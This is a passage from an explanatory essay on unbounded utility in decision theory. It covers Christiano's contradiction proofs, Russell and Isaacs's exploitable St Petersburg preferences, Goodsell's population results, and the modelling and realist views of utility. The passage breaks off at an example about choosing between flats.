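A single infinite prize does not produce the contradiction, which requires an endless list of ever-better prizes. Suppose someone thinks salvation is infinitely better than everything else, and the value of her other prizes is bounded. An even chance of salvation or nothing is worse than salvation for certain, so her list ends with salvation.

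### Prizes that alternate between good and bad

Christiano's second proof compares gambles only with a fixed, ordinary outcome, so it avoids the objection that dominance fails when both gambles are infinitely valuable. It requires outcomes that alternate between good and bad, each more than twice as important as the last. If the present state of affairs scores 0, the outcomes might be +1, −3, +9, −27, +81 and so on. The gamble yields these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on.

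Each outcome is twice as likely as the next, so if we know the result is one of two neighbouring outcomes, the earlier one has probability 2/3 and the later one 1/3. The table groups all the outcomes in two ways.

| Grouping | Possible results | Chance of the group | Average within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome first | +1 or −3 | 3/4 | −1/3 |
| | +9 or −27 | 3/16 | −3 |
| | +81 or −243 | 3/64 | −27 |
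| Bad outcome first | +1 alone | 1/2 | +1 |
| | −3 or +9 | 3/8 | +1 |
| | −27 or +81 | 3/32 | +9 |

In the first grouping, the gamble is a mixture of smaller gambles that are all worse than the status quo. In the second, it is a mixture of smaller gambles that are all better. The gamble must therefore be both worse and better than the status quo.

This proof assumes only that one cannot prefer each of two things to the other, and that if every branch of a gamble is worse than a given sure outcome, the gamble is worse than that outcome, and similarly for "better". Christiano found it hard to think of a more fundamental principle than the second. The proof does not apply to someone who holds that outcomes can be unboundedly bad but not unboundedly good, but a version of the first proof does, with losses in place of prizes.

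A variant uses indifference in place of dominance. Let each outcome be exactly twice as large as the last, with alternating signs: +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on. Every neighbouring pair averages exactly 0. If we pair each good outcome with the bad one after it, the gamble is a mixture of things exactly as good as 0, so it should be exactly as good as 0. If we instead leave +1 on its own and pair each bad outcome with the good one after it, the gamble is an even chance of +1 or of a mixture of things exactly as good as 0, so it should be better than 0. The variant assumes transitivity, that a mixture of things exactly as good as some outcome is itself exactly as good as that outcome, and that a mixture of a better and a worse thing lies strictly between them (the in-between rule).

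### The same conclusion from weaker rules

The dominance principle in the first proof implies that improving every branch of a gamble must improve the whole gamble. Some people reject this because they think adding a dollar to each prize need not improve a gamble that is already infinitely good. In a follow-up, Christiano replaced the principle with a weaker one, under which a gamble is at least as good as another if each of its branches is at least as good as the matching branch. He combined this with transitivity and the in-between rule.

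The new gamble, G, gives a 1/3 chance of nothing, a 2/9 chance of 1 year, a 4/27 chance of 3 years, and so on, with each chance two thirds of the one before. We now make G worse, or at least no better, in two steps.

1. Replace the prize of 1 year with nothing. The chance of nothing rises to 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9.
2. Match each remaining chance of a prize with an equal chance of nothing. For example, a 4/27 chance of 3 years and a 4/27 chance of nothing make an 8/27 chance of an even gamble between the two. Replace that even gamble with 1 year for certain, which is worse. In the same way, replace each even chance of 9 years with 3 years, each even chance of 27 years with 9 years, and so on.

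The matching uses up 4/9 of the chance of nothing and leaves 1/9. Call the result H.

| Gamble | Nothing | 1 year | 3 years | 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 |
| H | 1/9 | 8/27 | 16/81 | 32/243 |

Since neither step improved anything, G is at least as good as H. But each prize above nothing is 4/3 as likely under H as under G, so playing G is the same as having a 3/4 chance of playing H and otherwise getting nothing. H is better than nothing, because it gives an 8/9 chance of at least a year. The in-between rule therefore implies that G is worse than H, which is a contradiction.

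A person can keep the weaker dominance rule by treating all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good. But she then breaks the in-between rule, because she is indifferent between playing a St Petersburg game for certain and having a one-in-a-million chance of playing one. Pascal's argument has the same defect, because it treats tossing a coin to decide whether to wager as exactly as good as wagering outright. Christiano rejects any theory with this result, though he accepts that others may prefer to give up something else.

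The follow-up also gives a version of the alternating proof that needs neither strict dominance nor the in-between rule. The outcomes are +1, −2, +7, −14, +31, −62 and so on. In the first grouping, every pair averages exactly 0. In the second, the outcome left on its own is 1, and every pair averages exactly 1. The proof assumes that a gamble is at least as good as an outcome if all its branches are, and no better than the outcome if none of its branches is better. The gamble is therefore no better than 0 by the first grouping and at least as good as 1 by the second. By transitivity, 0 is at least as good as 1.

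### Paying to swap a known prize for a fresh gamble

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe what such preferences lead a person to do, using the example of Lin. She values money in proportion to the amount, ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their average, and follows dominance. She owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game with dollar prizes and values it more than any sum of money.

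Suppose the organiser announces that the ticket has won $16, then offers Lin a ticket for a new game in exchange for the prize and another $100. Lin should accept, because a new ticket is worth more to her than $116. Even a version of the game that pays nothing unless heads comes within 117 tosses has an average prize of $117.

Lin would also accept after any other result. If the first ticket had won $1,048,576, even a new game limited to 1,048,677 tosses would be worth the swap, and the full game is better than that. So she is certain to pay the $100. Yet before the announcement the two tickets were equally good, and she would not have paid anything to exchange one for the other. The organiser can then announce the result of the new ticket and make the same offer again. After ten rounds Lin has lost $1,000 and holds a ticket identical to her first.

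She would even give up her prize for a one-in-a-million chance of a new ticket, since that chance is also worth more to her than any finite sum. If she would make this swap whatever the result, she seems to have no reason to wait for it. She should then value a one-in-a-million chance of a ticket at least as much as the ticket itself, which breaks the in-between rule.

The exploitation stops if both games have the same limit. When each is limited to 117 tosses, Lin will pay $100 to swap a prize of $16 or less but will keep a prize of $32 or more, so learning the result helps her. In practice nobody could exploit her with the unlimited game, because the organiser would have to be able to pay prizes of any size. But the example is meant to test whether her preferences are coherent, and they would lead her to a foreseeable loss if someone made the offer, whether or not anyone does.

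In Russell and Isaacs's own version, a stranger across town offers Lin a second ticket, B, plus $100, for her ticket, A. The ride costs $50. Lin sets out, because B plus $50 is better than A. When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than the $116 she would get by trading, so she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever B had won. She ends up with A minus $50, when staying at home would have left her with A.

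Lin can lose money even if she foresees the trade. Suppose the stranger will visit, tell her what A has won, and offer to exchange it for B if she adds $100. She can pay $50 to cancel the visit. She knows that if the visit goes ahead, she will trade and end up with B minus $100. A minus $50 is better than that, so she pays $50 to avoid learning what her ticket has won. If she had let the stranger come and refused to trade, she would have kept A and paid nothing.

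She could resolve in advance to refuse and stick to it, but when the time came she would have to choose the option she then considers worse. Russell and Isaacs think this abandons decision theory as a guide to every choice except the first.

### The sure-thing principle for countably many cases

Lin breaks the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which extends the sure-thing principle that Leonard Savage made part of the foundations of expected utility theory. Under Savage's principle, if we divide the future into a finite list of cases, an option is better overall than another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some case that might happen. The countable version applies the same rule to infinite lists whose cases we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as each case has a probability above zero.

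Lin accepts the ordinary version of dominance, in which each case settles what she gets. The sure-thing principle also covers cases that leave something uncertain. Lin prefers the unknown ticket B to every possible result of ticket A, and the unknown ticket A to every possible result of ticket B. The principle would therefore make each ticket better than the other.

When the probabilities are fixed, the principle becomes a version of the independence axiom for infinite mixtures, and a contradiction follows in a few steps. A St Petersburg game is better than any of its possible prizes. The game is a mixture of those prizes, with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and it is also, trivially, a mixture of copies of itself with the same chances. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so by the principle the game is better than itself.

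Russell and Isaacs argue for extending the principle to endless lists because some of the best arguments for the finite version don't depend on the number of cases. People who violate the finite version can end up choosing plans that are worse whatever happens, giving something up to avoid information, and making choices they know they will regret. They may also reject the advice of a friend who shares their beliefs and values but knows more. Questions with endlessly many possible answers are also quite normal, since nobody about to look out of a window has a finite list of everything they might see.

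Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that dominated choices are not always irrational in infinite cases. Sometimes a person has infinitely many plans, each dominated by another, so she has to choose a dominated one. Lin's case is different because staying at home dominates the plan Lin ends up following, and no other plan dominates staying at home. Arntzenius and his colleagues also argued that a person who cannot control her future self is not irrational merely because her future choices spoil her present ones. That defence would also excuse violations of the finite principle.

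This does not prove the countable principle. Someone who already rejects the finite principle, perhaps because of Allais's gambles, has no reason to be persuaded by it. But someone who uses these arguments to defend expected utility theory for ordinary gambles needs to explain why they don't also work when the list of cases is infinite.

### Infinite values without unbounded ones

Bounded utility satisfies the countable principle because the expected utility of the whole gamble is a finite weighted average of the expected utilities of its branches, so improving the branches must raise it. But the principle does not require utilities to be bounded real numbers. Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She ranks gambles by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. So she prefers a 2% chance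 of the aquarium, with home otherwise, to a 1% chance of the aquarium and a 99% chance of the park.

Assigning one real number to each outcome cannot represent Maggie's preferences, but assigning a pair of bounded numbers can. The aquarium gets (1, 0), the park gets (0, 1) and home gets (0, 0). The averages for her two gambles are (0.02, 0) and (0.01, 0.99). She prefers the first gamble because its first number is larger, and she would compare the second numbers only if the first were equal.

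Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that all complete and transitive preferences satisfying the countable version of independence can be represented by giving each outcome a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1. The person prefers the gamble with the higher average first number, or the higher average second number if the first averages are equal, and so on. A sequence may have only one number, which gives ordinary bounded utility. It may also be transfinite, meaning that it has further positions after all the finitely numbered ones.

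Russell and Isaacs show that this is equivalent to combining the ordinary independence axiom with a condition they call Limitedness, which rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. Christiano's list of prizes is such a sequence.

Limitedness allows Pascal's infinite reward. If salvation occupies the first position, wagering outright is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because it gives a higher chance of salvation. Limitedness rules out an endless series of heavens, each infinitely better than the last, because some level of value must be the highest. The lower levels can continue without end. For example, a person might give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. Russell and Isaacs find this difference between the higher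 and lower levels surprising and do not try to defend it by intuition.

We cannot give Lin's ticket a utility by using a larger number system either. The ticket is better than any finite sum, so its utility would have to be higher than that of every finite sum. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so by dominance any guaranteed outcome that is better than every finite sum is also better than the ticket. No guaranteed outcome would therefore be exactly as good as the ticket, even if we invented new outcomes.

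Russell and Isaacs are unsure what to conclude, because some people with unbounded utilities seem perfectly reasonable. One is a version of Methuselah, borrowed from Arntzenius and his colleagues. For any chance, however small, there is some number of extra years such that he would prefer that chance of getting them to a sure dollar, which sounds like an ordinary love of life. But if no finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar, we can build a gamble that is sure to give him a finite lifespan, yet he would trade any finite lifespan for it, so he has all of Lin's problems.

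### Blaming only the gambles without an expected utility

One reply to Christiano is that his reasoning is valid but unbounded utility is not at fault. Every proof uses a gamble whose expected utility diverges. A person could have unbounded utilities and consider only gambles whose expected gains and expected losses are both finite. For example, if she wins 2ᵏ units with a chance of 3/4ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the possible prizes have no upper limit, but her expected winnings are 3 units.

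*Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) gave this position a mathematical basis by extending the standard theorems to unbounded utility for gambles with a finite average, including those that follow a bell curve. Finite mixtures of such gambles also have finite averages, but infinite mixtures may not. For example, each prize of a St Petersburg game is an acceptable gamble on its own, but mixing all the prizes in the usual proportions gives the game itself, which this view excludes. A defender of the view therefore has to reject the assumption that a person can rank every infinite mixture.

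Christiano's first answer was that this leaves her with no preferences about the excluded gambles, even in a thought experiment. She could reply that she can imagine a St Petersburg game without ever having the probabilities that would make it a real option. The dispute is then about what her probabilities are, or ought to be. Christiano thinks his own beliefs already give quantities such as the total number of happy people an infinite expected value. A few symbols can describe a number like 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, so someone who thinks simple descriptions are more likely to be true will give a population of that size a probability much higher than one in that number.

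A possible defense is that one person's decision is extremely unlikely to affect so many people. Christiano answered that a universe large enough for such a decision could also contain the same number of people in ordinary situations, all making similar choices. Pivotal decisions can therefore be rare even in a huge universe, and the stakes can still be enormous. He added that he had turned against unbounded utilities because of the incoherent answers they gave him, rather than because of impossibility proofs. With utility proportional to population, he could not get coherent answers to questions such as how valuable faster technological progress would be.

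Others proposed allowing only gambles with finitely many outcomes, which makes every expected utility finite and rules out the infinite gambles used in the proofs. Christiano doubted that the claim to have unbounded utilities would mean much under this restriction. Even if a person could face infinitely many different decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, her parents' decisions about how to raise her would affect what she did in all of them, so the parents would face infinitely many outcomes. A defender can reply that a finite mind only ever considers finitely many possibilities, but the list would still grow whenever a person thought of another, and their evaluation need not converge.

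Christiano's own, more drastic advice to anyone who will not give up unbounded utilities is to stop ranking probability distributions and look for some other way to describe uncertainty. He left open what that would be.

The reply about averages successfully defends consistency, since Wakker's theorem shows that unbounded utility is compatible with expected utility theory. But it restricts a person's beliefs instead of her preferences. Her probabilities for extreme outcomes must fall fast enough to keep every average finite, and her preferences alone give her no evidence that they should.

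### Limiting dominance

Another reply is that St Petersburg games cause problems for every theory, so a strange result about them is weak evidence against any particular one. Theorists developed the rules of choice for well-behaved gambles and may need to adjust them for others. On this view, the sure-thing principle is sound in general but does not apply to gambles that are better than all their possible outcomes.

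Christiano replied that the problem is more serious than strangeness. In the alternating proof, a person who keeps transitivity must accept that a mixture of gambles may fail to be even as good as some ordinary outcome, although each gamble in it is better than that outcome. He thinks the numbers such a person assigns to her options are no longer utilities in decision theory's sense. He also thinks these cases are too important to set aside, since they arise as soon as someone values a possibly enormous population in proportion to its size.

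The claim that every theory has equally serious problems is also doubtful. Bounded utility has problems too, but it satisfies the countable principle and never implies that a gamble is better than itself. The reply is more convincing as a defence of a limited rule than as a reason to ignore the proofs.

Stochastic dominance is an obvious candidate for that rule. It depends only on the overall chance of reaching each level of value, so regrouping a gamble's branches does not change its rankings. It does not rank Christiano's first gamble above itself, and it leaves the alternating gamble and 0 unranked. A person who accepts stochastic dominance but rejects dominance between uncertain branches avoids all these proofs, although many pairs of gambles remain unranked.

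### Welfare spread across many people

Zachary Goodsell proved in 2021 that when value depends on the welfare of many people, even stochastic dominance is incompatible with two other principles, impartiality and anteriority. The proof assumes that adding two people with the same welfare as everyone else sometimes makes an outcome better or worse. Impartiality is the principle that only the number of people at each level of welfare matters, not who they are. Anteriority is the principle that two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, if she exists, the same chances of each level of welfare.

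A simple case shows the conflict. Possible people fall into groups of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a fair coin decides who exists. Anyone who exists has the same happy life.

| First heads on toss | Chance | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Group 1 (2 people) | Nobody |
| 2 | 1/4 | Group 2 (4 people) | Group 1 (2 people) |
| 3 | 1/8 | Group 3 (8 people) | Groups 1 and 2 (6 people) |
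| 4 | 1/16 | Group 4 (16 people) | Groups 1 to 3 (14 people) |

A member of group 1 exists in the first gamble if heads comes on the first toss, and in the second gamble if it comes later, so the chance is 1/2 in each. A member of group 2 has a 1/4 chance of existing in each, and the members of every other group also have equal chances in the two gambles. By anteriority, the gambles are equally good. But the first always contains two more people than the second. If extra happy lives make things better and it does not matter whose they are, the first gamble stochastically dominates the second.

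This can happen only because the average number of people is infinite. The average population equals the sum of every possible person's chance of existing. If that sum were finite, two gambles that each gave a person the same chance of existing as the other did would have the same average population, so one could not always contain two more people than the other.

In 2023, Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed that stochastic dominance conflicts with two other principles, separability and compensation. Separability means that things a choice does not affect, such as the lives of people in a distant galaxy, make no difference to which option is better. Compensation means, roughly, that a large enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. Impartiality, the principle that it does not matter where people live, implies compensation. A total utilitarian, who ranks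 outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, has reason to accept all of these principles, so she cannot escape the conflict just by replacing the countable sure-thing principle with stochastic dominance.

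## Utility as a modelling tool rather than a quantity in the world

Christiano, Goodsell and others have proved that anyone with unbounded utilities has to give up some simple rule of choice. How much this should worry them depends partly on what they think utility is. On the modelling view, utility numbers summarise a person's preferences and mean nothing where those preferences do not fit the axioms. On the realist view, utility measures something that exists apart from choices between gambles, such as strength of desire or amount of welfare. If a calculation gives some outcome infinite utility, a modeller will conclude that someone has misapplied the theory, while a realist may conclude that the outcome is infinitely good.

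### Leaky abstractions

Programmers use the term "leaky abstraction" for a simplified description that works until the details it hides start to affect the result. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), by the software developer Joel Spolsky, uses TCP as its main example. TCP is the protocol that carries email and web pages across the Internet. It relies on a more basic protocol, IP, which may lose parts of a message, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. Software running TCP checks what arrives, requests new copies of anything missing or damaged, and puts the parts back in order.

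A programmer can therefore write an email program as if the network never lost anything. But if the cable is cut, the new copies cannot arrive either, and if the network is overloaded, everything arrives very slowly. The programmer then has to think about cables and traffic, which TCP was supposed to make unnecessary. Spolsky thinks that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some degree, and that people can deal with the leaks competently only if they know what the abstraction hides.

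Seamus Bradley's *Leaky abstractions in the foundations of decision theory*, an article in The Reasoner (2017), applies the term "leaky abstraction" to Savage's decision theory. Savage divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. People have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. In Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, all three are propositions, and an act is a proposition that the person can make true or false at will. Bradley compares this to a computer's memory, where everything is a number. Programming languages still separate numbers that stand for letters from numbers to be added up, because the sum of two letters has no meaning. Savage's three categories are a similar convenience, built on Jeffrey's single category of propositions.

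The convenience is lost when an act affects which state comes about. Suppose a student treats passing and failing an exam as the two states. Studying affects her chance of passing, but dominance ignores this. It seems to favour going to a party instead, because she would rather have gone to the party whether she passes or fails. Bradley suggests that such cases need something like causal decision theory, which takes account of the effects of acts.

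The idea extends naturally to infinite and unbounded utility, though the article does not discuss them. A utility is one number that represents many preferences between gambles, and we can rely on it only where those preferences have the right structure.

### Infinite utility on the modelling view

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem constructs utilities from a person's preferences, without assuming that the person already had any. On the modelling view, the traveller's utility of 20 for a year of travel means only that she finds a one-in-twenty chance of that year, with Amsterdam otherwise, exactly as good as Cardiff.

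By continuity, every outcome better than Cardiff has such a chance p above zero, so its utility, 1/p, is finite. Therefore, no outcome can have infinite utility if the preferences satisfy continuity.

If she says that heaven has infinite utility, she may mean that she would give up Cardiff for any chance of heaven, however small. She would then be describing her preferences, not reporting a measurement of heaven, and the theorem does not cover preferences like these.

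The slope of a hill is a similar case. Slope is the height gained divided by the horizontal distance covered. On a vertical cliff the horizontal distance is zero, so the division has no answer, and we have to describe the cliff another way, such as by its angle of 90 degrees. Calling its slope infinite does not mean that it has an enormous quantity of slope. Likewise, someone who would give up anything for any chance of heaven may have consistent preferences, which we can describe with a pair of numbers for each outcome, as with Maggie, who put the aquarium above everything else.

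#### Testing a claim of infinite value

We can test whether someone assigns infinite utility to a good by asking what she would give up for a small chance of it. Suppose she must choose between a long, good life and a gamble that yields the good with some probability and an immediate, painless death otherwise. Let death have utility 0 and the long, good life utility 1. If she would take the gamble at a chance of one in a billion, the good has a utility of at least a billion for her.

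The chance could instead be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Winning a one-in-ten-million lottery fourteen times in a row is a hundred times more likely. If she prefers to keep her life at these odds, the good has a utility below 10¹⁰⁰, which is enormous but finite, and her choices about the good may satisfy continuity after all.

The test can disprove a claim of infinite utility but cannot prove one. Accepting the gamble at a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ shows only that the utility is at least 10¹⁰⁰, and one can always ask about a smaller chance. People must also take the stated chance as given, since many would otherwise refuse simply because they did not believe the offer.

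What people say may differ from what they do. Someone might think that an extra minute of prayer each day would slightly improve her chance of salvation, and still spend that minute on breakfast. She is not acting as if salvation had infinite utility. She could reply that this is weakness of will and that she ought to pray. The test should therefore be which choice she would endorse after reflection, though that is harder to determine.

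There may be no exact answer. DRMacIver argues in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* that real people know probabilities only to a limited precision. When two options are nearly equal, a person will choose partly at random, perhaps picking one 60% of the time. This imprecision hardly matters for ordinary goods. If the traveller confuses a chance of 0.75 with one of 0.76, her utility for Bangkok changes by 0.01. But if she cannot tell a chance of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻¹², she cannot tell a utility of a billion from one of a trillion.

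DRMacIver also argues that the theory is useful only in small areas of life where people know the best and worst outcomes well, because with larger stakes even choosing lunch becomes a version of Pascal's wager. The point about precision is good, but this conclusion is too strong, because the theorem does not require a best or worst outcome. The traveller added a year of travel to her scale without changing any other number, and she could keep adding better outcomes in the same way.

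### Finite utilities without a limit

The modelling argument is much weaker against unbounded utility, which can meet all four axioms when gambles have finitely many outcomes. If someone values saving n lives at n units of utility, for every n, the model covers every outcome, and she could in principle measure the utility of each.

The hypothesis in *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) is that for every probability, however small, some outcome is important enough that it is worth giving up one's life for that probability of it. Someone who refuses a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of one prize has not rejected this hypothesis, because she might accept the same chance of a better prize. To reject it, she has to say that for some probability, no prize would be good enough.

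The theorem does not cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but a person can still have preferences about them. Christiano's proofs use only preferences, so treating utility as a modelling tool does not remove the contradiction. To avoid it, the person has to change their preferences, drop a rule of choice or stop applying that rule to such gambles. The modelling view also does not exclude gambles with one enormous finite prize, such as Pascal's mugging.

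### Starting from preferences

People who defend unbounded utility often start with a quantity, such as the number of happy lives, and then look for the act that maximizes its expected value. This makes unboundedness seem harmless, since nothing appears to stop the number of lives from growing. On the preferences-first argument, a utility function is useful only if it describes how a person would choose, so we should first decide what conditions her preferences meet and then work out which functions could describe them.

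Savage's axioms apply this approach to all gambles, including those with infinitely many outcomes. One axiom, P7, requires roughly that if a person prefers one option to every possible result of another, she finds the first at least as good as the second. It is hard to see why anyone would want to break this rule, but together with Savage's other axioms it implies that utility is bounded.

Two St Petersburg games show why. Game B is the usual game, with prizes in units of utility. Game A is the same except that it pays 3 units instead of 2 for heads on the first toss. Each game is better than getting any finite number of units for certain, so each is better than every possible result of the other. By P7, each game is then at least as good as the other, so they are equally good.

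But A gives a larger prize than B if the first toss is heads, which has probability 1/2, and the same prize otherwise. By the ordinary sure-thing principle, A is better, which contradicts the claim that the two games are equal. The problem doesn't arise if utility is bounded, because the prizes cannot keep doubling.

Someone who drops P7 can keep unbounded utility, but Savage's other axioms do not guarantee that her utility function describes her choices between infinite gambles. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not guarantee this either. She can therefore accept either that utility is bounded or that expected utility does not rank every infinite gamble. The contradictions come from assuming both that utility is unbounded and that it applies to all gambles.

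According to Goodsell, Savage bounded the utility of outcomes, while von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Jeffrey, allowed outcomes of any finite utility but no single gamble whose prizes have unbounded utility. Goodsell thinks both positions have serious drawbacks. He instead develops theories that keep unbounded utility and most of the classical principles, and proves that these theories are consistent.

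On the preferences-first view, a utility function only encodes what a person prefers, so if no coherent preferences match it, it never described her values properly. For someone who accepts P7, this is a good reply to the common defence of unbounded utility that people should not change their values to make the mathematics easier. But another person might, after careful thought, be surer that each extra life always adds the same value than she is of P7. The preferences-first argument gives her no independent reason to trust P7 more. On this view, though, she can't use the function as evidence for her preference, because the function only summarises it.

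#### Giving up preferences between gambles

Christiano advises people with unbounded preferences to stop ranking gambles, and he doubts that a utility function is the right abstraction for such preferences. He would rather ask directly whether, for every universe, there is another so much larger that a person would care only 1% as much about what happens in the smaller one.

Christiano might care twice as much about a universe of size 10³⁰ as about an equally simple one of size 10²⁰, or hardly any more, but not ten billion times as much. Someone who does care that much more may be in the same position as a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that further philosophy could not help such a person.

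Giving up preferences between gambles would avoid the contradictions, but we would also lose the theorem's only means of measuring utility. A person would then have only a ranking of outcomes, which is not enough to decide even whether to carry an umbrella. Any replacement for these preferences would have to guide such everyday decisions.

### The realist view

Realists think the modelling view gets the explanation backwards. The traveller accepts certain gambles because she strongly wants to go to Cardiff, and it would be strange to say that the strength of her desire consists in accepting them. People can also notice how strongly they want things without thinking about chances. Someone who has drunk nothing for twelve hours wants a glass of water far more than she wants a slightly better seat on the train. If strength of desire is a real feature of the traveller's mind, her choices between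 gambles are evidence of it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature.

A realist can also give the scale a natural zero and a common unit. Anything a person is indifferent to could have utility 0, and the unit could be the value of a glass of water after twelve hours without a drink. "Twice the utility" would then have a definite meaning, and we could compare one person's utilities with another's, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not allow. But the comparison assumes that the water is worth about the same to everyone, which people's choices alone cannot confirm.

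Strength of desire gives little support to unbounded utility, because there may be a limit to how strongly a person can want something. Welfare gives it much more support. If a million people have good lives on one planet, and an identical planet is so far away that neither affects the other, the lives on the second planet are just as good for the people living them. Two such planets therefore seem to contain twice as much welfare as one, and a thousand planets a thousand times as much.

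Adding another planet of happy people does not make anyone's existing life worse, so total happiness seems to have no upper limit. With infinitely many such planets, or one happy life that never ended, the total would be infinite. A realist about utility sees no reason to call this a failure of a model, because the people would exist and be happy whether or not anyone had preferences about them.

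Goodsell treats decision theory as a branch of ethics and defines utility in terms of the value of gambles. An outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as one of utility 3 because a 1/4 chance of the first adds as much value to a gamble as a 1/2 chance of the second. This resembles the traveller's procedure, but it concerns how good the gambles are, regardless of what anyone prefers. Goodsell observes that many plausible ethical theories imply unbounded utility. If one of them is true, some tiny chances are worth great sacrifices, and a person who prefers not to make those sacrifices is mistaken.

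### Amount of welfare and utility for choice

The usual reply is that total welfare and the utility used for making choices are different scales. The axioms allow them to differ, as in Tarsney's example of a rescuer who always prefers to save more people even though her utility levels off as the number saved grows. An outcome can even have infinite welfare and finite utility.

Suppose a person gives n more good days of life a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), and an endless series of good days a utility of 1. She always prefers more days to fewer, and prefers the endless series to any finite number. A life of 30,000 good days, or about 82 years, has a utility of about 0.03. She would therefore trade that life for a gamble between the endless series and immediate death only if the chance of the endless series were above about 3%. Her preferences meet every axiom, including continuity, although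 the welfare at stake is infinite.

Altruism is an everyday case in which utility and welfare differ. Thoma (2026) points out in *The precision fallacy* that people's choices do not track their own interests when they act for others. A firefighter who accepts a serious risk of death to save a child places a high utility on the child's survival, but we can infer little from this about her own welfare.

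The realist can reply that the two scales should still match when someone is choosing on behalf of others. Suppose a thousand people are in danger. Tarsney's rescuer, who cares only about saving lives, prefers a 51% chance of saving ten of them, selected by a fair lottery, to a 50% chance of saving them all. Her choice gives each person about a 0.5% chance of survival instead of 50%, so it is far worse for everyone in danger.

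In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that the preferences of each person and of society as a whole meet the usual axioms, that society's utility depends only on the utilities of individuals, and that some further technical conditions hold. Someone who ranks outcomes by such a sum cannot value helping one person less merely because she has already helped many others. The theorem does not determine the weights, because the unit on each person's utility scale is arbitrary.

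This is a strong reason for the scales to match when we know who is affected, but it does not show that utility is unbounded. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, and if each of a thousand people has bounded utility, the sum of their utilities is bounded too. A realist could extend the reasoning to possible people and treat two gambles as equally good when they give every possible person the same chances. The total could then grow without limit as the number of people grows. But Goodsell (2021) proved that this principle and impartiality together can conflict with stochastic dominance when the expected population size is infinite. The argument for matching is therefore weaker in some of the cases where unbounded utility causes the most trouble.

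### A failed model still leaves a choice

One objection to the modelling view is that people still have to choose when the model fails. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* discusses the possibility of creating infinitely many new universes in laboratories. If a donor could affect whether this happened, a utilitarian argument would seem to require her to spend everything on promoting or preventing it, depending on whether she expected the universes to contain more happiness or more suffering. According to the essay, it is unconvincing to reply that we should ignore the infinite. A donor who ignores the new universes and buys malaria nets has still chosen the nets over trying to affect whether the universes are created, and we can ask her to justify that choice.

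A modeller can agree that the donor needs a reason without agreeing that the reason must be an expected utility. If two acts differ only in their chance of salvation, the one with the higher chance is better by stochastic dominance, with no need to multiply by infinity. A person who puts salvation above everything else can also rank acts by pairs of numbers, comparing the numbers for salvation first. In harder cases, she can follow Spolsky's advice to programmers and look at the details behind the abstraction, which here are what she prefers and why.

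A donor who has never thought about infinitely many universes may have no preferences about them, in which case the modelling view gives her no guidance. A realist can at least tell her to investigate how much happiness and suffering the universes would contain. But if the total is infinite, a realist who uses ordinary expected utility faces the same ties that Hájek found in Pascal's argument. The modelling view is therefore an incomplete guide to action, though ordinary expected utility does no better here under a realist interpretation.

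### Using the model's limits as an excuse

Another objection is that anyone could escape an unwelcome conclusion by saying that it lies outside the model's range. For instance, someone who does not want to give money to distant strangers might claim that utility theory does not apply to them. To prevent this, we can ask her to name the axiom that fails and give an example of a choice that violates it. Her dislike of the conclusion should not count as the example.

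The claim about infinite utility meets this standard. The axiom is continuity, and a person violates it if she prefers any nonzero chance of salvation to a sure dollar. We can establish this before asking whether she should lead a religious life.

A large finite utility does not meet the standard so easily. Suppose someone would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 2,000 people than save one person for certain. But she would not give up saving one person for certain to get a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion. Both gambles save two people on average. All the utilities are finite and each gamble has only two outcomes, so the theorem covers both choices. She could say that her utility for saving lives levels off, which is consistent with all the axioms.

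Alternatively, she might say that she has no settled preference about two trillion lives, because she cannot imagine so many. Her preferences would then violate the completeness axiom. That is a reasonable position, but it means she does not prefer refusing the gamble to accepting it, so she can't use her lack of a preference to show that refusing is better.

### Who may change the numbers

Anyone may change the zero or the unit of a utility scale, because this does not affect any choice. The modelling and realist views disagree about changes that do affect choices.

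On the modelling view, utilities describe a particular person's preferences, so they should change when her preferences change. DRMacIver gives the example of accepting a durian, a strong-smelling fruit, the first time someone offers it and refusing it the next time. This need not be inconsistent, because people can learn how much they like the fruit by tasting it. A person may also revise her preferences after noticing that they violate an axiom she accepts. But she cannot lower a utility to avoid an unwelcome result while keeping all the preferences it summarises, because the new number would misdescribe those preferences.

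Other people can estimate a person's utilities, but they may be unable to correct them even when that person's preferences are plainly inconsistent. Thoma illustrates this with someone choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

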